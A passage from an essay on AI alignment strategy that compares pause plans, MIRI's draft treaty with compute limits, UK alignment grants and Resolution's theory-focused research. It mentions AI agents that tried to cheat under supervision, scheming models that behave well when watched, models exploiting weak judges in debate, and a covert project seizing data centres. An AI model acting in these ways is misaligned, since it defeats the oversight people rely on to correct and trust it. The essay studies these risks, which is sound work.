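### Months under Plan C, years under Plan A

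The two plans ask for much the same research, with very different amounts of time.

| | Plan C | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the pause | Most of a lead of 1 to 12 months | About five years in the scenario |
| Standard for handoff | Systems good enough to improve on themselves safely, with limited confidence about the risk | Near certainty that the systems are fully aligned, and proof if possible |
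| If the research is late | Hand over at high risk, or let a rival overtake | Continue the pause for as long as the deal lasts |

Under Plan A, researchers who found a deep flaw in a model could start again with a new architecture. They would be tempted to patch the existing model under Plan C, because retraining might use up the whole lead. Plan A also gives outsiders years to find mistakes that the first researchers all shared, which Bowkis and colleagues expect to remain however many times the experiments are repeated.

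More time also keeps other options open. If alignment proves too hard, Greenblatt and Larsen suggest copying human minds into computers, so that people could think as fast as AI systems and wouldn't have to trust them. They guess, very uncertainly, that this would take three to five years with a massive effort and help from powerful AI. They consider the project almost hopeless under Plan C.

A Plan C company whose research was failing could also stop and let its rivals overtake it, then put everything into safety and offer them the results. Greenblatt and Larsen call this "self immolation". They think people may later see it as the obviously right choice, but that chief executives would almost certainly refuse. The rivals also might not use the results.

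Mowshowitz points out that Plan A makes sense only if alignment is hard enough to need it and still easy enough to solve before the deal unravels. That range could be wide. A company with a six-month lead couldn't solve a problem that takes four years with expert AI help, but the work would fit comfortably into the scenario's pause. Kokotajlo thinks researchers would probably succeed if governments carried out Plan A really well. He doesn't expect governments to do so, and overall he thinks researchers won't solve alignment in time.

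### Publishing everything

Under Plan A's "total research transparency", AI companies would publish how they train their models, including the architectures, training methods and alignment techniques. They would keep customers' conversations private and wouldn't release the models themselves. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this transparency the "beating heart" of the plan.

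Kokotajlo expects transparency to improve safety research and to let outsiders see when a company is cutting corners or building hidden loyalties and biases into its models. It should also discourage companies from looking for better algorithms, since their competitors could copy any they found. The plan is for progress to come mainly from adding chips, because inspectors can count chips and governments can destroy them.

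The most worrying objection is that publication would spread dangerous ideas. One commenter thought researchers would probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware, and then controlling the big data centres would no longer protect anyone. He wanted to restrict advanced AI knowledge to researchers with security clearances and make leaking it a serious crime. He also wanted American and Chinese officials stationed in each other's laboratories.

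An author replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks and the companies' safety cases. He was open to a stricter version if governments had the will and could limit the harm. Another participant objected to the proposed alternative because, if the two governments alone had the efficient algorithm, either could run it in secret, and the deal would be weakest when cheating was most dangerous.

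A different commenter doubted that transparency would slow research much, because a company can profit from a discovery before its competitors catch up. Romeo Dean, one of the authors, largely accepted a similar point on a podcast and said that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation. Another critic argued that regulation could be weak too, and imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a training method that makes its model slightly smarter. In this scenario, the American regulator has 200 staff and a long list of other complaints, and several competitors have copied the method by the time it understands what happened. This critic thought governments could slow algorithmic progress by no more than a factor of two, and trusted them much more to control chips and factories.

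Like another reader, I find it hard to see how the plan's transparency fits with its promise to make progress reversible. If the deal collapsed in 2038, governments could destroy the new data centres but could not withdraw eight years of published research. Every serious developer would start the new race with the same ideas, so no careful company would be far enough ahead to pause. Plan A does acknowledge that it is probably impossible to solve alignment without improving algorithms along the way, and it includes this improvement in its forecasts.

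### Research that nobody can easily check

Some of the research is close to philosophy. Before handoff, people have to decide what values the systems should have and how far they should obey governments. After handoff, the systems will face moral questions that nobody has settled. A commenter on *AI 2040* noted that the scenario doesn't explain how its superintelligences became good at philosophy, and doubted that this skill would come automatically with greater intelligence.

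An author agreed that it might not, called this a big concern, and wished the team had thought and written about it more carefully. He answered that under Plan A many people would have years to work with roughly human-level systems, and he hoped they would make progress.

Much of the difficulty is in training, because philosophy is a clear case of the fuzzy tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues. Greenblatt and Larsen warn that AI systems are good at producing philosophical arguments that only look valid. They suggest testing whether a model can rediscover unpublished results in theoretical alignment research, or whether a model limited to what people knew in 2005 can come up with ideas about AI strategy that have since held up. Training on hard problems in physics or mathematics might also improve a model's reasoning elsewhere. They admit this would make models more capable in general and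 could speed up AI development.

These tests work best when somebody already knows the answer. For a new moral question, people would have to judge the argument themselves, and extra years help only if people get better at judging.

### The case for a longer stop

*AI 2040* also sketches Plan S, for shutdown, in which governments freeze AI capabilities. The authors prefer Plan A mainly because they expect a shutdown agreement to break down eventually, and the race to resume with little gained from the delay. But one of them told a critic that Plan S was a serious proposal and "might even be better than Plan A".

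Plan S lets chip factories keep expanding slowly. One commenter called this a mistake because more and better chips would make the eventual race faster. Another proposed that the United States, its allies and China destroy many of their existing chips, along with the factories and specialized machines needed to make more. He thought that if the agreement then failed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild, which would give them time to negotiate a new one.

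An author thought giving up advanced computing might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about secret projects. A hidden project with 100,000 chips would gain little under Plan A, because everyone else would have powerful AI too. If the world had given up advanced computing, the same project might slowly improve its algorithms until it could automate AI research, and no rival could respond. The commenter replied that spies would probably find the project, that its chips would wear out in about five years, and that countries willing to blow up their own factories would be willing to bomb it. He also thought a secret project could do more damage under Plan A, because it could try to take over existing data centres and robots. The author didn't think the answer was obvious.

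They would also need something useful to do with the time. One supporter of a longer stop wanted to use it to make people more intelligent, so that wiser people could decide whether and how to build superintelligence. An author answered that smarter people might just race faster, and that raising intelligence across the population would take at least 40 years. He put as much hope in better public debate and in making developers prove their systems are safe as in raising intelligence.

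The supporter suspected that their underlying disagreement was about how hard alignment is. He thought people might be further from understanding it than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon. If he is right, the scenario's five-year pause would end with the problem unsolved. Plan A allows a longer wait, but only for as long as the deal behind it holds.

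## MIRI's draft treaty, a halt until alignment is solved

MIRI's researchers also doubt that five years would be enough, and their draft treaty of November 2025 is meant to let governments keep a halt in place for decades. MIRI itself spent much of its history trying to solve alignment, and came to favour a halt because it thought this work was failing.

### From research to policy

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems reason, and in 2017 it began projects that involved more engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI,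 wrote that the 2017 push had "largely failed".

MIRI (2024) said in a strategy update early that year that it now thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. It believed that researchers understood far less than they needed to, and that most of them worked on side issues or assumed away the central difficulties.

Two events in 2023 also influenced the decision. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of MIRI's staff had expected, and politicians and the public took warnings of extinction more seriously than MIRI had thought they would. MIRI still considered a treaty very unlikely to save humanity, but every other plan it knew of looked worse. It put policy and public communication ahead of research, and continued some alignment research in case policy gave it enough time to succeed. In an end-of-year update in December, MIRI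 (2024) called an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier AI research.

Some people close to MIRI disagreed. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, wrote in a footnote to the strategy update that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term. She wanted more experimental work and more help for regulators writing safety standards. She also expected to achieve more by persuading company decision-makers than by hoping for strong regulation within three years.

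One reader thought people might solve alignment within ten years. The reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original approach to the problem, and many of them shared the same background assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem was too hard. The reader added that Einstein's and Darwin's breakthroughs had seemed sudden to most of the world. This is a good reason not to infer too much from MIRI's record, but it doesn't show whether the breakthrough will come before superintelligence.

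A commenter defending MIRI's strategy accepted that timing was crucial and said they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention" without the premise that researchers won't solve alignment in time.

### What the treaty would stop

MIRI's proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), argues from the weaker premise that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a halt. The treaty would start with the United States and China, which would then bring in other countries. It would limit the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in a training run.

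| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Under $10^{22}$ FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and it may use only techniques on an approved list |
| Over $10^{24}$ FLOP | Banned |
| Over $10^{23}$ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

The upper limit is below what some developers had already used to train models. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times as much, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models were over the limit. People could keep using these models, and companies could keep selling access to them, but nobody could train new ones on that scale.

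Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, form a cluster about the size of a well-funded university lab's. They would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one.

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it. A limit on computation is easier to enforce but becomes less useful as researchers learn to build equally capable models with less computation.

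### Why the treaty restricts research

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If that continued, a model that needs $10^{24}$ FLOP when the treaty starts would need only $10^{22}$ after

$$t = \frac{\ln(10^{24}/10^{22})}{\ln 3} = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln 3} \approx 4.2\ \text{years}$$

Anyone could then train the model without telling the inspectors. Sixteen chips, few enough to go unmonitored, would do in a week what had once taken them two years. Governments could keep lowering the thresholds, but they would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

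Progress may also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of average progress. And the estimated average may be too low. In December 2025, MIRI's governance team published an analysis suggesting that the computation needed to match an existing capability might be falling by a factor of 60 a year, which would shorten the 4.2 years to about 13 months.

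The treaty therefore also restricts research into better AI methods. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that making such research illegal would cut the effort going into it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, cutting effort to 10 percent would stretch the 4.2 years to 42. That is probably too optimistic, because the remaining researchers could concentrate on the most promising ideas and might have help from AI systems.

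They would also be hard to catch. Scher cites a finding that developers had worked out about half of the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would need more chips to find out which of its ideas worked at scale. The restrictions would probably slow progress a great deal without stopping it.

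### Which alignment work would stay legal

Article VIII restricts research on new training methods for general-purpose AI that would bring it significantly closer to superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computation needed. It also restricts research on better AI chips and ways of spreading training across scattered computers, which would make the treaty harder to enforce. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal. Neither Article VIII nor Article IX, which deals with enforcement, mentions alignment research.

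A separate version of the treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It is stricter than the November text and restricts any improvement to frontier methods that would make models more capable or efficient, as well as all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The November text restricts research into those other kinds only if it would materially advance towards superintelligence or undermine enforcement.

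Applied to the main kinds of alignment research, the rules would probably work out as follows.

| Research | Probable status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability on existing models | Legal | Reading a model's workings is not a way of training a better one |
| Safety testing | Legal, with possible exemptions from the training limits | Article IV allows exemptions for safety evaluations |
| Mathematical theory of safe AI | Mostly legal under the November text, doubtful under the book's version | It might count as research into another kind of AI |
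| New training methods for alignment | Legal in small runs if they don't make models much more capable | Runs over $10^{22}$ FLOP may use only approved techniques |
| Building more capable AI to do the research | Banned in practice | The training limits rule it out |

New training methods are the hardest to classify. Training on human feedback, for example, made models both more useful and better behaved, so an official could reasonably call it alignment work or a capability improvement. Scher proposes having AI systems check researchers' code for violations, and his example of a finding is "this code implements a novel training algorithm, thus constituting restricted research". That description would also fit most new alignment training methods. Under the November proposal, inspectors would treat an unfamiliar method in a medium-sized run as evidence of a violation.

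Small experiments would be much easier. A half-hour run on 16 H100s, about as long as the runs in Anthropic's experiment with automated researchers, uses roughly a 350th of the lower threshold. Researchers could try many ideas at that scale without needing approval for the computing power, as long as the ideas themselves were legal. But they would often need approval from the technical body that runs the treaty before testing whether a method also worked on large models.

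### Who decides and who pays

The research division of the treaty's Coalition Technical Body, with a representative from each member country, would classify restricted research as controlled, which means legal but monitored, or prohibited. It could also move the boundaries as AI changed. The United States and China would each have a veto over its decisions, so either could block an alignment technique that it suspected of helping the other, however useful the technique was for safety. In the book's version, a council of 15 countries would settle most questions by majority vote.

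Neither version specifies exactly which research the division should restrict. Scher's 2026 paper lists 28 possible ways to check that countries are complying, but doesn't address this question. Two of the 28 would require researchers doing controlled work to register their plans in advance and submit their papers for review before publication. If much alignment research were controlled, outsiders would have fewer chances to find mistakes in it than under Plan A.

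Under Article IX, each country would set up an agency to penalize prohibited research and stay in touch with people whose work comes close to it. The treaty's inspectors could interview them, monitor where they work, and place auditors in their organizations. Scher thinks the penalties could plausibly include prison. Alignment researchers who had worked at AI companies would be obvious people to watch, since they know how to build frontier models. Article IX would give them a secure way to report a dangerous discovery made by accident, which should help, but a researcher unsure whether a project was legal might still choose a different field.

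The treaty doesn't require anyone to pay for alignment research. The United States and China would fund the coalition's regular budget, and the technical body would develop better ways to monitor chips. The commentary on Article IX mentions a programme that kept former Soviet nuclear scientists employed on peaceful work, as a model for supporting AI experts who lose their jobs. Governments could pay those experts to work on alignment, although Scher and colleagues don't propose it there.

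Support for alignment appears elsewhere, but none of it would bind a government that signed the November text. The book's version lets countries contribute voluntarily to alignment and interpretability research. The appendices to the November paper recommend funding safety research now and describe a stage after the treaty takes effect when the world focuses on solving alignment and other problems.

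This omission is serious because a halt might not last. That risk is the AI Futures Project's main reason for preferring Plan A to its own shutdown option, Plan S. The benefit of a ten-year halt would depend heavily on how much alignment research was done during it. If the treaty discouraged that research and didn't provide funding for it, the halt could end with too little progress on alignment.

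### What would end the halt

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions. Alignment researchers should have a years-long record of solving alignment problems, and there should be an established consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence. There should also be strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI, and a single, globally monitored project to develop superintelligence cautiously. Governments might add other conditions, such as a plan for dealing with mass unemployment.

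These conditions are part of the paper's argument, and Scher and colleagues say the details are open to debate. The treaty itself would have no end date. It would be reviewed at a conference every three years, and both the United States and China would have to agree to any amendment. In practice, the halt would end when both governments were persuaded that it should, or when one of them abandoned it.

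Researchers could build up part of the record by looking for hidden problems in the models that already existed, trying to fix those problems, and seeing whether the fixes held for years. Those models would give them far more to study than MIRI had in 2013. But they couldn't train a much more capable model to see whether their methods still worked. The record would therefore cover AI only up to about the level at which the halt began, and confidence about superintelligence would have to come mostly from theory.

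A second danger is that people could be persuaded too easily. A commenter on MIRI's 2024 update worried that MIRI would lose its credibility if there were "fake" progress in alignment that most people couldn't tell from real progress. During a halt, the same confusion could lead governments to restart development. Requiring a track record of several years gives some protection, because it allows more time for a false solution to fail.

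*A Narrow Path*, another plan for preventing extinction from AI, calls for a new science and "metrology" of intelligence, meaning a reliable way to measure it, and for engineering that makes AI safe by design. This work would follow once governments have prevented rogue superintelligence and built a stable international system. Good measurement would help with the problem that forced Scher and colleagues to regulate computation instead of capability. But knowing what makes a system intelligent would also help people build more intelligent ones, and a safe design might be a new kind of AI. Some of the research that *A Narrow Path* calls for could therefore be illegal under the book's version of MIRI's treaty.

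Tens of thousands of people signed a shorter demand in October 2025. Their statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last until most scientists agree that developers will keep it safe and under control, and until the public firmly backs the work. The consensus test would be hard to apply because the statement doesn't specify which scientists count or what evidence should persuade them. OpenAI's 2023 plan set a similar test, but OpenAI had not committed to stopping if scientists weren't convinced, whereas the statement would keep the prohibition in place.

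Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would set the limit earlier. He wants to "close the gates" to artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches people in all areas) as well as to superintelligence, and to build something else instead. The more people could get from the alternative, the less pressure alignment researchers would face to declare the problem solved.

### The dispute over automated research

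A halt might not need to last decades if AI systems could do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues accept that this might work if companies had a detailed plan and were far more cautious than they are today, but for two reasons they still call relying on it an irresponsible gamble.

The first is that aligning superintelligence looks difficult, so early human-level systems may not manage it quickly. More capable systems would have a better chance, but building them increases the danger that the research is supposed to remove. *Distillation of the AI2040 Alignment Roadmap* describes a similar difficulty. If safety turns out to need conceptual research that is hard to check, and AI systems are comparatively bad at it, they may already be speeding up AI development enormously by the time they can take over safety work.

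Supporters of automation can answer that early systems need only align the next model, as Leike planned, or could work for years in vast numbers, as they would under Plan A. If human experts could eventually solve alignment, it is reasonable to think that a huge AI workforce of similar ability could do it sooner. But this assumes that humans can solve the problem and that they would recognize a correct solution.

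The second argument is that the early systems may be neither aligned nor controllable. People would need either aligned systems or a way to get honest work out of misaligned ones. Scher and colleagues think each is unlikely on its face, and that confidence in either would be hard to justify.

Anthropic's experiment with automated researchers is a partial answer, because the agents did useful work under supervision even though some tried to cheat. But a benchmark could score their work, and a scheming system asked to judge whether its successor was safe would be much harder to supervise.

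Scher and colleagues wanted the halt to begin before anyone built AI that could automate AI research. In August 2025, they judged that using existing models would not obviously bring superintelligence much closer. A year later, AI companies had handed much of their research work to AI systems. A treaty signed now would probably have to control how people use existing models as well as the training of new ones, which Scher and colleagues warned would take more invasive measures. Scher's list of 28 measures includes checking what people ask AI systems to do and preventing the spread of systems that can do AI research.

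Governments could let the same systems work on alignment in monitored data centres without allowing anyone to train a stronger model. This would avoid the most serious problem raised in the first argument, since nobody would be building more dangerous systems to get better help. It would not answer the second argument, because people would still have to decide how far to trust the systems they had.

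### Whether people should attempt alignment at all

Soares and Yudkowsky go further than MIRI's official position. According to a footnote to the 2024 update, both think humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment "at its current level of cognitive ability". They would first make people more intelligent, for instance by copying human minds into computers, and then leave alignment to the smarter people.

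Soares's proposal is also meant to solve a practical problem with ending a halt. Regulators may find it hard to tell when it is safe to build more capable AI. MIRI argues in its update that human enhancement carries far lower risks and that it is much clearer what would count as success.

This comes close to opposing alignment funding, but the footnote is about what humanity should attempt and doesn't tell donors to withhold grants. MIRI kept a portfolio of alignment research, and the footnote says its staff had different levels of hope. Still, a donor who agreed with Soares and Yudkowsky would have little reason to fund today's research as a route to a solution, and good reason to fund work on a halt and on human enhancement.

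Their proposal also has difficulties. Greenblatt and Larsen assumed help from powerful AI in their estimate for copying human minds, but a halt would limit that help. Other ways of making people more intelligent could be slow, though a few hundred much more capable researchers might be enough. A halt would have to hold throughout, and the enhanced researchers would then still have to solve alignment.

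Alignment research may also be worth funding even if today's researchers can't finish it. Thiergart wanted technical work that would give regulators and company leaders better arguments about the danger. Anthropic gave research a similar purpose in the most pessimistic of its 2023 scenarios. An experiment that shows a model scheming could build more support for a treaty than another campaign. Some donors may still hold back because they fear the research will speed up AI development or make racing look responsible.

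MIRI's main complaint in 2024 was that alignment research was too slow, and a halt is the natural remedy. It would make each year of research more valuable, because the results would be more likely to arrive before superintelligence. The extra years would help much less if Soares and Yudkowsky are right about human ability. Donors who accept MIRI's complaint but not Soares and Yudkowsky's view have good reason to fund alignment research alongside the campaign for a halt, particularly since the November treaty doesn't oblige governments to pay for the research.

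## Britain's Alignment Project and the Resolution grant

Some governments already pay for alignment research, though MIRI's treaty wouldn't require any to do so. In July 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for researchers outside the leading AI companies. A year later, the institute's former chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had co-founded a non-profit called Resolution and secured a grant more than four times the size of the British fund.

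### From £15 million to £27 million

The Alignment Project began with about £15 million from a coalition of governments, charities and companies. Some of the support was computing power, which Anthropic and Amazon Web Services supplied, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025) quotes a launch offer of up to £5 million for computing.

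By February 2026, new backers had added £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, nearly half of the increase and about a fifth of the total. Microsoft also joined, but the government didn't say how much the company gave.

According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in eight countries. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and would average about £450,000 if the whole fund went to the 60 projects.

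Each shortlisted team spent four weeks improving its proposal with a research sponsor, and a panel without the sponsors then assessed the proposal. The rules in the AI Security Institute's *How to apply* also allowed each funder to score applications by its own criteria, which could give AI companies some influence over research into the dangers of their own products. OpenAI says its money did not affect the selection process and only paid for more of the projects that reviewers had already vetted. At the average grant size, the money would have covered about a dozen projects.

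OpenAI gives its reasons in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. It thinks companies are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, but have no such advantage in many other kinds of useful work. It also wants outsiders to pursue ideas that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working on more capable systems. Dung and Mai similarly argued for funding methods that fail in different circumstances.

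### What the grants pay for

The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets out two problems: how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. The institute divided these into questions for particular academic disciplines, hoping to attract people who had never worked on AI.

Complexity theorists, for example, study which problems become easy or hard as computing resources grow. In its *Computational Complexity Theory* agenda, the AI Security Institute asks them when a person or a weak AI system can reliably supervise a stronger one. It invites proofs that a method works and proofs that it can't.

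The institute also wants to test supervision methods on people when AI systems aren't yet good enough to carry them out. An earlier experiment at OpenAI shows why this is useful. Beth Barnes, whom Irving had hired, asked pairs of people to debate the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. She hoped to find rules under which the honest debater would win. She fixed several flaws in the rules, but one remained. A dishonest debater could give a long, complicated argument with a mistake that neither debater could find. The honest debater could say only that there was probably a mistake, and couldn't point to it when the dishonest debater asked.

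Irving told 80,000 Hours that nobody has a good solution to this problem, which researchers call obfuscated arguments. He thinks it could affect any method that relies on AI systems to explain their work to a weaker judge. Experiments on current models may not reveal it, because their debates tend to fall apart after a few turns.

Three of the funded projects show how varied the work is.

- **Scientist AI.** LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and training discourages the checker from pursuing goals. Another component tracks where web text came from and how far to trust it, so that the system doesn't mistake opinions for facts.
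- **Rules and incentives.** Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are applying the economics of incentives to AI. They study how a system adapts to its users' preferences over time, and how designers could use its memory to shape its behaviour. An employer can't make an employee forget a conversation, but a company could put the same question to an AI system many times without letting it remember its earlier answers.
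- **Predictable training.** Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a method called Energy Conserving Descent. Ordinary training is a little like a ball rolling downhill and losing energy until it comes to rest, and researchers can't easily predict where it will stop. In the Stanford method the ball keeps its energy, and its movement follows a known probability distribution. The researchers hope to use this to steer training away from simple, misaligned solutions.

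Dung and Mai had suggested public funding for Scientist AI, and the LawZero grant provides some of it. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, so the final panel's independence matters more. The Stanford project could help capabilities as well as safety, since the researchers will also test whether a change to the transformer speeds up training and improves performance.

### The second round

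When the government announced the grants in February 2026, it said a second round would open that summer. In mid-March the AI Security Institute was still telling applicants to expect one. By 13 August the institute had posted a notice on its web page *The Alignment Project* saying it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". It still expected to offer other academic grants.

The institute gave no reason in the notice, but a likely explanation is lack of money. According to the same page, the first round's awards totalled over £27 million, which was the whole fund as of February. A second round on that scale would therefore have needed new contributions.

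Staff departures may also have contributed to the round's cancellation, though there is no direct evidence that they did. In June, members of the alignment team that ran the project left to start Resolution, and others planned to follow. They would have been hard to replace quickly, because each shortlisted proposal needed four weeks of help from a sponsor who understood the subject, and Irving says the institute finds senior researchers much harder to hire than junior ones. He says he left because it was better for his partner to be back in the United States.

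### Trust as a reason to pay

The British government presents alignment research partly as a way to get people to use AI. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption". The department expects wider adoption to raise productivity, shorten medical scans and create jobs.

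Many alignment researchers are more worried about human survival. Irving thinks some training methods may have no safe outcome, so that a developer who pushed one far enough would kill everyone. On that view, faster adoption is a minor benefit, and it could do harm if it brings dangerous systems into use sooner.

Both arguments support work that makes AI systems more reliable, but they can lead to different priorities. If a grantee proved that a popular way of supervising AI can't work on systems much more capable than people, the result would be awkward for a minister who wants the public to trust AI, but extremely valuable to someone trying to prevent extinction. Public trust is also a poor measure of success, because people might trust a scheming model that always behaved well in front of them.

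When the project launched, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, talked about protecting the public from AI's most serious risks, and the February announcement warned that powerful models might become hard to control. The research agenda is closer to these concerns than to Narayan's argument, because it covers risks to collective security and invites negative results. But if a future government cared only about adoption, it could reasonably move the money to something more immediate, such as making hospital software more accurate.

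### Safeguarded AI

Britain also has a larger programme, Safeguarded AI, which is more ambitious about proof. Transformer reports that the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, announced £59 million for it in 2024. That is more than twice the final total for the Alignment Project, which ARIA also backs.

Safeguarded AI seeks mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do. People write a model of the system's surroundings and a precise description of the outcomes they want to avoid. The AI system must then supply a plan and a proof that the plan is safe enough, and a simpler program checks the proof. For an AI system that manages an electricity grid, the model would cover power stations, transmission lines and changes in demand, and the proof would show that the chance of a blackout stays below an agreed limit.

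This approach is attractive because nobody has to trust the system that wrote the proof. But the guarantee covers only what is in the model. If the engineers left out a hacker or an unusual storm, the plan could fail even though the proof is correct. The approach seems best suited to narrow jobs in well-understood settings. It would be much harder to apply to a superintelligence advising a government, because the advice would affect people in countless ways and nobody knows how to define every unacceptable outcome precisely.

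### A large grant to one organization

Resolution also wants stronger reasons for confidence than good behaviour in tests. Its founders came from the AI Security Institute and Timaeus, a small research group that studies how neural networks learn. Resolution launched as Sequent in June 2026 and aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, many of them in Berkeley.

In July, Resolution announced $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calling it the funder's biggest technical AI safety grant so far. By Transformer's count, Coefficient gave only about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in all of 2024.

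Resolution will get $108 million as a base, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The other $52 million depends on its success in hiring and its need for computing power. Resolution will use the money to pay researchers well above academic salaries and to buy chips for small and medium-sized experiments and a lot of AI labour. It doesn't plan any large training runs. It will pass on a small part of the grant to other groups.

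Coefficient confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. The Alignment Project announced its awards almost seven months after its launch, though it had to choose among hundreds of applicants. The longer process produced more variety, with 60 teams testing different ideas. Resolution is trying to get variety inside one organization by giving a handful of research directors control over their own areas and hiring.

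It has a good argument for putting them together. If separate groups share ideas only every six months and superintelligence is two or three years away, they will have four to six chances to learn from one another before then. Researchers in the same building can share ideas every day. A large organization can also afford the security that AI companies may demand before they share their best models.

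The disadvantage is that Resolution may take experienced people from a field that has few. Resolution admits this and says it doesn't plan to hire researchers who still need substantial mentoring. Much of the grant will therefore go to better pay and more computing power for existing researchers, and the number of people working on alignment may not rise much.

### The case for theory

Irving's main worry is that good behaviour won't carry over to systems that exceed human abilities. He and Amodei disagreed about this when they worked together at OpenAI, and sketched the argument on blackboards in 2018 or 2019. Amodei expected a model trained on good behaviour to generalize well as it became more capable. Irving thought nobody could count on such generalization because the move past human level would be so large a change.

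Irving's examples come from much weaker systems. Around 2022, a DeepMind model called Sparrow had learned to avoid racist answers to factual questions. After the researchers also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. A Go program trained only against a weak player learns moves that beat that player, then loses badly to a strong one. He thinks a model that trains against human judges could similarly learn to exploit their mistakes.

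Neither example shows that a superintelligence would go wrong. Tom Reed, who interviewed Irving, suggested that more capable models might generalize better. Irving conceded that this may be true, and also mentioned an OpenAI paper in which training on some kinds of good behaviour improved others. Resolution plans to study when this happens. Irving thinks that the companies' plans could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

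Researchers can't experiment on a superintelligence, so they need a substitute. AI companies mostly use their latest models, the closest they have. Researchers can also design small experiments that reproduce a problem they expect later, as Barnes did with human debaters. The third option is to describe a superintelligent system mathematically and work out what would happen. Irving says AI companies do hardly any of this because they have learned from decades of success to rely on experiments.

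One thing Resolution hopes to produce is an asymptotic guarantee, which is a proof that a training method becomes safe enough if developers put enough into it. In a simple form, it says that

$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid n) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } n \ge N$$

Here $n$ is the amount of some resource, such as training time or data, $\varepsilon$ is the highest tolerable chance of unsafe behaviour, and $N$ is the amount that is enough to meet that limit. A proof may establish that $N$ exists without showing how large it is. The guarantee would be correct but of no practical use if $N$ were a thousand years of training.

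ARIA's approach would check a particular plan, while this kind of guarantee covers a whole way of training. Resolution doesn't expect to prove such a guarantee for real neural networks. It intends to prove results under simplifying assumptions about training, then try to change real training to fit those assumptions more closely. How much confidence this provides will depend on how well real training matches the assumptions.

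It also needs several kinds of theory at once. A theorist might prove that when two AI systems debate, both do best by being honest at equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy. The proof doesn't help if training never brings the systems to that equilibrium. Resolution wants specialists in learning theory to work out which outcomes training can reach, while others look for debate rules that make those outcomes safe.

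### Automating the theory

Resolution expects AI systems to do much of this work. It thinks theory is unusually suitable for automation because a computer can check a formal proof, and it cites frontier models' recent progress on open mathematical problems. In Bowkis and colleagues' terms, proving a theorem is a crisp task.

But someone still has to choose which theorem to prove. An AI system could correctly prove that a supervision method catches every false statement, and the method could still miss a model that misleads people using only true statements. Deciding whether a definition covers everything that matters is a fuzzy task, and Resolution's founders suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics.

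They want people with good research judgement to make these choices, and they plan to test theoretical predictions in experiments. A mistaken idea would then have to get past both a proof and an experiment, which is better than either check alone unless both rely on the same faulty definition. Resolution cites the warnings of Bowkis and colleagues, and says it isn't confident that automation will work in time even if the AI systems aren't scheming.

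The approach would be most useful if AI became excellent at mathematics long before it became good at everything else. Irving doubts that it will, because he thinks skill at fuzzy tasks lags behind skill at checkable ones by less than a few years. This is one of his main reasons for expecting superintelligence soon. If he is right, Resolution will have powerful mathematical help for only a short time before superintelligence arrives.

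### Irving's timetable

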